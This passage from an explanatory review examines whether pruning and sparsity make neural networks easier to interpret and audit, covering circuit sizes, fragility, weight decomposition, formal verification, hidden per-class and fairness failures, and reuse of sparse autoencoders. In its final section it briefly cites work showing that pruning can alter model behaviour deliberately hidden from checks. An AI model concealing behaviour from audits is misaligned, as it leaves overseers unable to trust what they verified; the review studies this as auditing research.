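For circuits, the control shows that both steps increased their size. When Zhang compared just these three models, finetuning alone added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. For single units, the control changes the conclusion. Zhang took the 50 hidden units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on each class and measured how well each unit's activation separated that class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure was how many classes a unit responded to. (Zhang reports this as an entropy, which the table converts to the equivalent number of equally favoured classes.)

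| | Dense | Finetuned only | Wanda 70%, finetuned | Wanda 90%, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Classes per unit | 25 | 30 | 30 | 45 |

As the second column shows, finetuning made the units worse at separating classes. The units of the model pruned to 70% separated classes slightly better than those of the finetuned control, but in DeiT-B pruning made separation worse. Across the measures of units, sparse autoencoder features and attribution maps, finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons.

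Frankle and Bau's study of units lacked this control, and so did the work on tree-structured text networks that attributed less coherent units to retraining. Zhang's results make the retraining explanation more plausible, although they come from a different kind of network.

### Pruned models break more easily

When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy and the finetuned control kept 74%. Models pruned to 70% sparsity kept only 50% to 55%, and those pruned to 90% kept 1% or 2%. Apparently a dense model has enough spare capacity to lose some nodes at random, and pruning removes it. In this sense, a pruned model's decisions depend on a larger share of its nodes.

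This fragility can make explanations look better than they are. One test of an attribution map deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks the model's confidence. A rapid fall suggests that the map ranks the important pixels first. The maps for pruned models did better on this test, but the models' confidence also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%.

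Fragility could also inflate the pruned models' circuits, because the search ablates most of the nodes. To check this on 20 classes, Zhang replaced the ablated nodes' activations with activations from other photographs instead of averages. The distilled model at 70% sparsity still had larger circuits than the dense model, but at 90% there was no clear difference.

Other details of the search also affect the results. When the search processed all the photographs of a class before the others, the distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points larger when the order was shuffled. Without the LayerNorm clamp, the pruned circuits were slightly smaller than the dense ones, though within the margin of error. Some of these changes are larger than the differences in the main comparison, so the safest reading is that pruning did not shrink the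 circuits, and that how much it enlarged them is less certain.

### Organised during training or cut afterwards

Zhang lists several limits. Both models are vision transformers trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and Zhang removed individual weights, so the results may not extend to other designs or to pruning that removes whole units. The DeiT-B circuits cover only 20 classes. The margins of error reflect differences between classes but not variation from repeating the finetuning or the search. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was about 20 points lower, so those models fail the first premise regardless of the third.

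The results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found much smaller circuits in sparse models. Zhang hypothesises that training with a limit on connections can organise a computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes parts of a computation that formed without one. The short finetuning after pruning may repair the computation without reorganising it.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Gao and colleagues studied language models and mainly counted connections. Drori found fewer nodes in two of three tasks, but most of his circuits benefited from amplification by LayerNorm.

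Zhang proposes to train the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights. If the hypothesis is right, its class circuits should have fewer nodes than the dense model's at equal fidelity, but pruning the dense model to the same sparsity after training should not shrink its circuits. A further test would vary when pruning starts. If circuits shrank only when pruning started early, that would support Zhang's explanation. If they also shrank when pruning started late but was followed by enough training, the amount of training under the sparsity limit would matter more than when the limit was introduced.

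### Rewriting the weights instead of deleting them

A third approach describes a densely trained network's computation in terms of new parts, while preserving what the weights do as closely as possible. Work on this approach suggests that such a computation can still have a simpler description.

Suppose four inputs feed four units through 16 connections, each with a weight of 1, so that all four units compute the same total. Deleting any connection makes one of the totals wrong. But a single new unit could add up the inputs and pass the total to all four units, which would give exactly the same answers with eight connections. Deletion alone could not produce this smaller network, because the original has no intermediate unit that computes the total.

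Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method that Yan and colleagues applied to GPT-2, looks for such parts when it replaces a weight matrix *W* with two sparse ones, *A* and *B*. It fixes the total number of nonzero weights and minimises

$$\text{average over } h \text{ of } \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the list of activations that the matrix receives on a sample of text. The error therefore counts most for the kinds of input the model actually gets. The method improves *A* with *B* fixed, then *B* with *A* fixed, and repeats.

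Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in language models with up to 27 billion weights. The resulting circuits generally had fewer units and connections than equally accurate circuits from rival methods, and fitting the replacement took less than 1% as much data. The advantage disappeared when they used factorisations that reproduce the matrix exactly but connect each new unit to almost everything, so the sparse connections seem to matter as well as the new units.

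This complicates Zhang's hypothesis, since here the sparsity also arrives after training. Zhang answers that factorisation, unlike pruning, does not have to keep the original units. If so, the choice of units may be a bigger obstacle to smaller circuits after dense training than the computation itself. However, the evidence so far addresses only whether the new circuits are sufficient and necessary, which Drori's circuits show is a weaker property than being faithful.

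Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, put more weight on faithfulness. Their method splits each matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece detects one pattern, $v_c$, in its inputs and responds by adding one pattern, $u_c$, to its outputs. The pieces can have many connections, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The method keeps the number of pieces that matter for any one input small.

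To identify which pieces matter, training searches for the most damaging way to remove the others, fully or partly, and adjusts the pieces until even that removal changes the output little. This guards against the cancellations that can make the results of a circuit search misleading.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found attention pieces with recognisable roles that were spread over several heads, and used what they had learned to rewrite by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The method is expensive, though, and may not yet reproduce every model well. In Yan and colleagues' tests on single matrices, the original version was not accurate enough to include in the comparison of circuits, and they had to use a modified one. (They were promoting a competing method.)

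### Small circuits in models nobody has pruned

Dense models' decisions may also be simpler than people assumed, even when described in terms of the models' original units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked hidden units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set each of the others to its average value.

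About 200 of the model's hidden units, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough to recover almost all of its preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of that preference. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier work had mostly looked at the numbers that a block of hidden units sends to the next layer, each of which mixes contributions from many units. Arora and colleagues looked at the hidden units' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used RelP, which estimates importance more accurately than the usual method, and this closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

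The hundredfold change from redefining the parts is larger than the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues obtained by training sparse models, although the two figures measure different things. Zhang's result could also depend on how the parts are defined, because the nodes in Zhang's circuits include many of the mixed numbers. Zhang checked this by counting only hidden units and attention heads. The dense models' circuits then contained 7.3% of them, and the pruned models' circuits were still larger, by 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points.

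The 200 units do not fully explain how Llama chooses a verb. The count excludes the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb, and every sentence follows one of four simple templates. On more varied tasks, Li and Subramani found that the important hidden units overlapped little from one example to the next. Still, the result makes it harder to show that sparsity simplifies decisions, because a fair comparison must also use the best available search and the most suitable units for the dense model.

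## What an auditor can and cannot check in an adapted network

The argument's fifth premise is that reading the parts a network uses is enough to check the network. Even if the other four premises held and someone had a faithful account of one decision in a small, accurate network, an outside reviewer, such as a regulator or a hospital considering a purchase, would still need to know whether that account was enough to approve the network.

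Auditability is how well an auditor can check claims about a network. It depends on the claim, how much work the check takes, and how likely the check is to miss a failure. In the pneumonia example, a hospital could easily find out whether the model rates asthma patients as low risk by running some of their records through it. Showing that the model makes the same mistake for no other group of patients would be much harder, because someone would first have to think of the groups.

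Auditors can fall back on random testing, but it tends to miss rare failures, which reading the network is supposed to catch more reliably. If a network fails on 1 input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs, and someone has to know the right answer to each.

### Known and unknown behaviour

An auditor can check an adapted network for a behaviour they already have in mind. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit showed that long lists were a likely weakness, and an auditor who had read the circuit could have confirmed the problem with a handful of examples. Sparse weights reduced the work by leaving fewer connections to trace.

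But the search for that circuit started from a task someone had already specified. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that methods of this kind are powerful when the behaviour is known in advance, but none gives a global account of what a model contains. To rule out an unknown behaviour, an auditor would also have to understand everything outside the circuit and whatever else the circuit's parts do.

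The descriptions of single weights are an attempt to explain a model without starting from a task, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description. Even among the weights whose removal does the most damage, only about a quarter have one. The descriptions were also tested only on text similar to the training data, and an auditor looking for hidden failures would care at least as much about unusual text.

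Even for a known behaviour, a circuit's output can differ from its model's. Zhang tested each class circuit on 100 photographs, half of them from the class, and the circuits agreed with their models on about 90%. Random circuits of the same size agreed on at most 68%, so the real circuits capture much of the models' behaviour, and the restoration test suggests that they contain the right weights. But a reviewer who approved a model based on its circuit would be wrong about what the model does with about one in ten of these photographs.

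Very small networks are the exception. Lu and colleagues' pruned network had only 18 combinations of activation levels, so a reviewer can go through all of them, including any that nobody had thought to ask about. This is the best case for using pruning to help auditors, and it depends on the list of combinations being short enough to read in full.

### Proofs that cover every input in a range

Formal verification can rule out failures without anyone having to interpret the network. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a claim holds for every input in a given range, even when there are too many inputs to test individually. A typical claim is that a network will still recognise a particular picture of a 7 if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

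The main difficulty is the ReLU, which behaves differently for positive and negative totals. If a unit's total keeps the same sign over the whole range, the verifier can replace the ReLU with a simpler rule. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. Ten undecided units can produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 can produce more than a million.

Removing connections can settle whether some of these units are on or off. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ and is on when the total is positive. Its inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and each can move by 0.1. The total is 0.7 and can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it stays between 0.4 and 1.0 and the unit is always on. If the unit had ten more connections, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5 and contributions that cancel out for this picture, the total would still be 0.7 but could move by 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. It could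 then be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.5, so the unit could be on or off.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) measured how much sparse weights help verification. They also point out that verifiers benefit from having fewer variables. The table shows their results for handwritten digits, where each row adds a step to the one above.

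| Training | Test accuracy | Images proven safe | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| With a penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 seconds |
| With small weights removed | 98.99% | 89% | 12 seconds |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, because the proofs were slow. The other rows had a two-minute limit. Most of the gain came from the penalty, and pruning added seven percentage points. Adding a second penalty, on undecided units, made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

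Easier verification is the clearest practical benefit of sparsity for auditing, and it came with almost no loss of accuracy. It does not depend on the network having few units. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all undecided. The results were much weaker on harder images. They could prove only 20% of CIFAR-10 photographs safe when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range.

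Verifiers have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks range from ACAS Xu, a group of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools did not necessarily prove every claim about these networks. Size alone does not determine whether a claim can be proved, since a claim about very small changes to one image can leave most of a large network's units decided.

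Each problem in the contest consists of one network, one claim and a time limit, and the time limits for a whole set can total at most six hours. Verifiers can have bugs, and a tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, compared with the 10 it gets for a correct one. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

A correct proof rules out every failure its claim covers, but someone has to write the claim. Stating it in terms of inputs and outputs is easy for "no small change to this image alters the answer", but not for "this language model has no behaviour that its users would object to", and removing connections doesn't make that one easier to state.

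### Failures that an average hides

An auditor who lacks a proof will probably rely on test scores, and people usually report a pruned network's average accuracy, which can hide a large loss on a single class. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and pruning cuts its accuracy on one of them from 90% to 40% while leaving the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

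Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, were the first to show this kind of damage systematically. They trained 30 copies of an ImageNet classifier at each level of pruning, then looked for classes whose accuracy changed clearly more or less than average. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

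| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with an unusual change, out of 1,000 | Images with a different usual answer, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The statistical test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the result at 30% is weak, though the results at higher levels are not. Some of the flagged classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

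The unpruned network correctly classified only 40% of a sample of the images with changed answers, compared with 77% of all images. People whom Hooker and colleagues asked to look at such images judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the apparent damage was therefore to answers on images with no clear right answer. Other images had a clear right answer but were hard to classify, such as photographs of crabs that belong to one of two similar species.

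Careful pruning can avoid much of the problem. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities and measured how far the networks exaggerated links between those attributes and characteristics such as sex or age. If men make up 80% of the people wearing a necktie but 85% of those the network labels as wearing one, the exaggeration is 0.05. The exaggeration hardly grew until pruning had removed 90% to 95% of the weights. Iofinova and colleagues credit their better results to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer.

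The exaggeration grew faster once pruning removed more than 95% of the weights, yet average accuracy was higher with 99% removed (91.5%) than with none removed (90.4%). A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that pruning had improved the network.

In a newer example from speech recognition, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*) removed whole layers from the part of a system that processes sound, retrained the part that connects it to a language model, and compared error rates for seven ethnic groups. The table shows the percentage of words the system got wrong.

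| Layers removed, out of 32 | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate but raised it for the group that already had the highest. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers, the two groups in the table, had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, though the error rate for Black speakers remained about twice that for Asian speakers. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once. On a second collection of recordings, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen. *Less Is More?* (2025) reports that, in language models that summarise opinions, fairness generally declines as pruning increases.

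A reviewer should ask for the error rate of the worst-served group or class, as Kolluri and colleagues recommend. This works only for groups that someone has thought to label. Comparing the pruned network's output with the original's on each image requires neither group labels nor correct answers. In Hooker and colleagues' study, this comparison would have cut the number of images to inspect at 90% sparsity from 50,000 to 5,136.

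An auditor can also use the original network to decide where to look before any pruning. In Iofinova and colleagues' experiments, the answers that changed were mostly ones the original had been unsure about. When they corrected the sparsest network's answers for the 10% of photographs that the original was least sure about, the average exaggeration fell by 35%. In vision transformers, Zhang found that classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy.

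### Reusing tools built for the original network

Some auditing tools, such as sparse autoencoders, are trained on a particular network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a long list. Training one takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would like to reuse the original model's autoencoder after pruning.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model still works after the model is pruned. They used GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and removed half of each model's weights with a pruning method called Wanda. In one middle layer of Gemma, the old autoencoder accounted for 86.7% of the variation in the numbers passed to the next layer, and a new one trained on the pruned model accounted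 for 88.3%. They also tested whether the autoencoders could be used to change one fact about a city or a Nobel prize winner without changing others. The new autoencoder did better on all three facts about cities, and the old one did better on all three about prize winners.

This comparison of two tools on the pruned model suggests that a reviewer can often skip the retraining. It does not establish that the features kept their meanings, because it did not compare the model before and after pruning.

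The same research group made that comparison a year later. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept each autoencoder fixed and pruned four language models, with 70 million to 9 billion weights, by 25%, 40% and 50%. They proved that the autoencoder's reconstruction error after pruning is limited by

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{error before}} + (1 + L)\,\varepsilon\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2$$

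Here $\Delta W x$ is the change that pruning makes to a layer's output, and *L* is the most the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input. If the error before pruning is 1, *L* is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the error after pruning is at most 4. The limit is lowest for pruning methods that change the activations least, however much they change the weights. In theory, SparseGPT therefore ranks first, Wanda second and magnitude pruning last.

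Reviewers may be unable to use the features even when the reconstruction is good, so Gupte and colleagues ran two further tests. They first switched off the features that carry a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measured how much the classifier improved. They then switched off the features for one concept and checked whether this affected other concepts. The table gives the averages for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights removed.

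| | Predictions preserved (1 is perfect) | Removing a misleading cue | Affecting only the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

With Wanda, the score for preserving predictions did not fall, but the scores on the other two tests fell by 21% and 28%. With SparseGPT, they fell by 31% and 39%. (The paper's text gives the losses for both methods as 15% to 25%, which is too low for these layers.) A reviewer who checked only the prediction score would think the tool still worked as before. Wanda also did better than SparseGPT on most measures in both Gemma models, although the theory ranks SparseGPT higher.

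It is hard to say how much of this decline is due to the tool, because the models had no further training after pruning and Gemma-2-2B was badly damaged, with a perplexity of 212 under Wanda and 141 under SparseGPT. In Mistral-7B, Wanda slightly improved the score for removing a misleading cue. Neither study included a pruned model that had recovered its accuracy through finetuning, which a company would be more likely to release.

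### When an audit goes out of date

If a network grows and shrinks only during training, an auditor can examine the finished version. Problems arise if its structure changes after the audit, and according to Gupte and colleagues, companies often compress a model after the interpretability work on it is complete.

An audit applies to the weights the reviewer examined. Pruning and retraining made many of Frankle and Bau's unit labels outdated, and finetuning alone changed the units in Zhang's vision transformers. Egashira and colleagues, whom Gupte and colleagues cite, showed that pruning can alter behaviour that someone deliberately hid from checks.

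A proof about a network can sometimes remain valid after the network changes, if the proof has enough margin. Suppose a verifier has shown that the score for the right class stays at least 0.2 above every other score for all inputs in some range. If pruning changes each score by at most 0.05 anywhere in that range, the lead shrinks by at most 0.1 and the right class still scores highest. If the scores could change by 0.15, the lead could shrink by 0.3, and the auditor would need a new proof. Proving a limit on how much the scores change is itself a verification problem.

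Growth with frozen units makes review easier, because after each addition a reviewer only has to read the new unit and the weights into the outputs. The reviewer would still have to repeat all tests of the network's answers, since these changes can affect the answer to any input. A network that keeps growing in use, as Jin and Li's did on a long series of tasks, would need those tests again after every addition.
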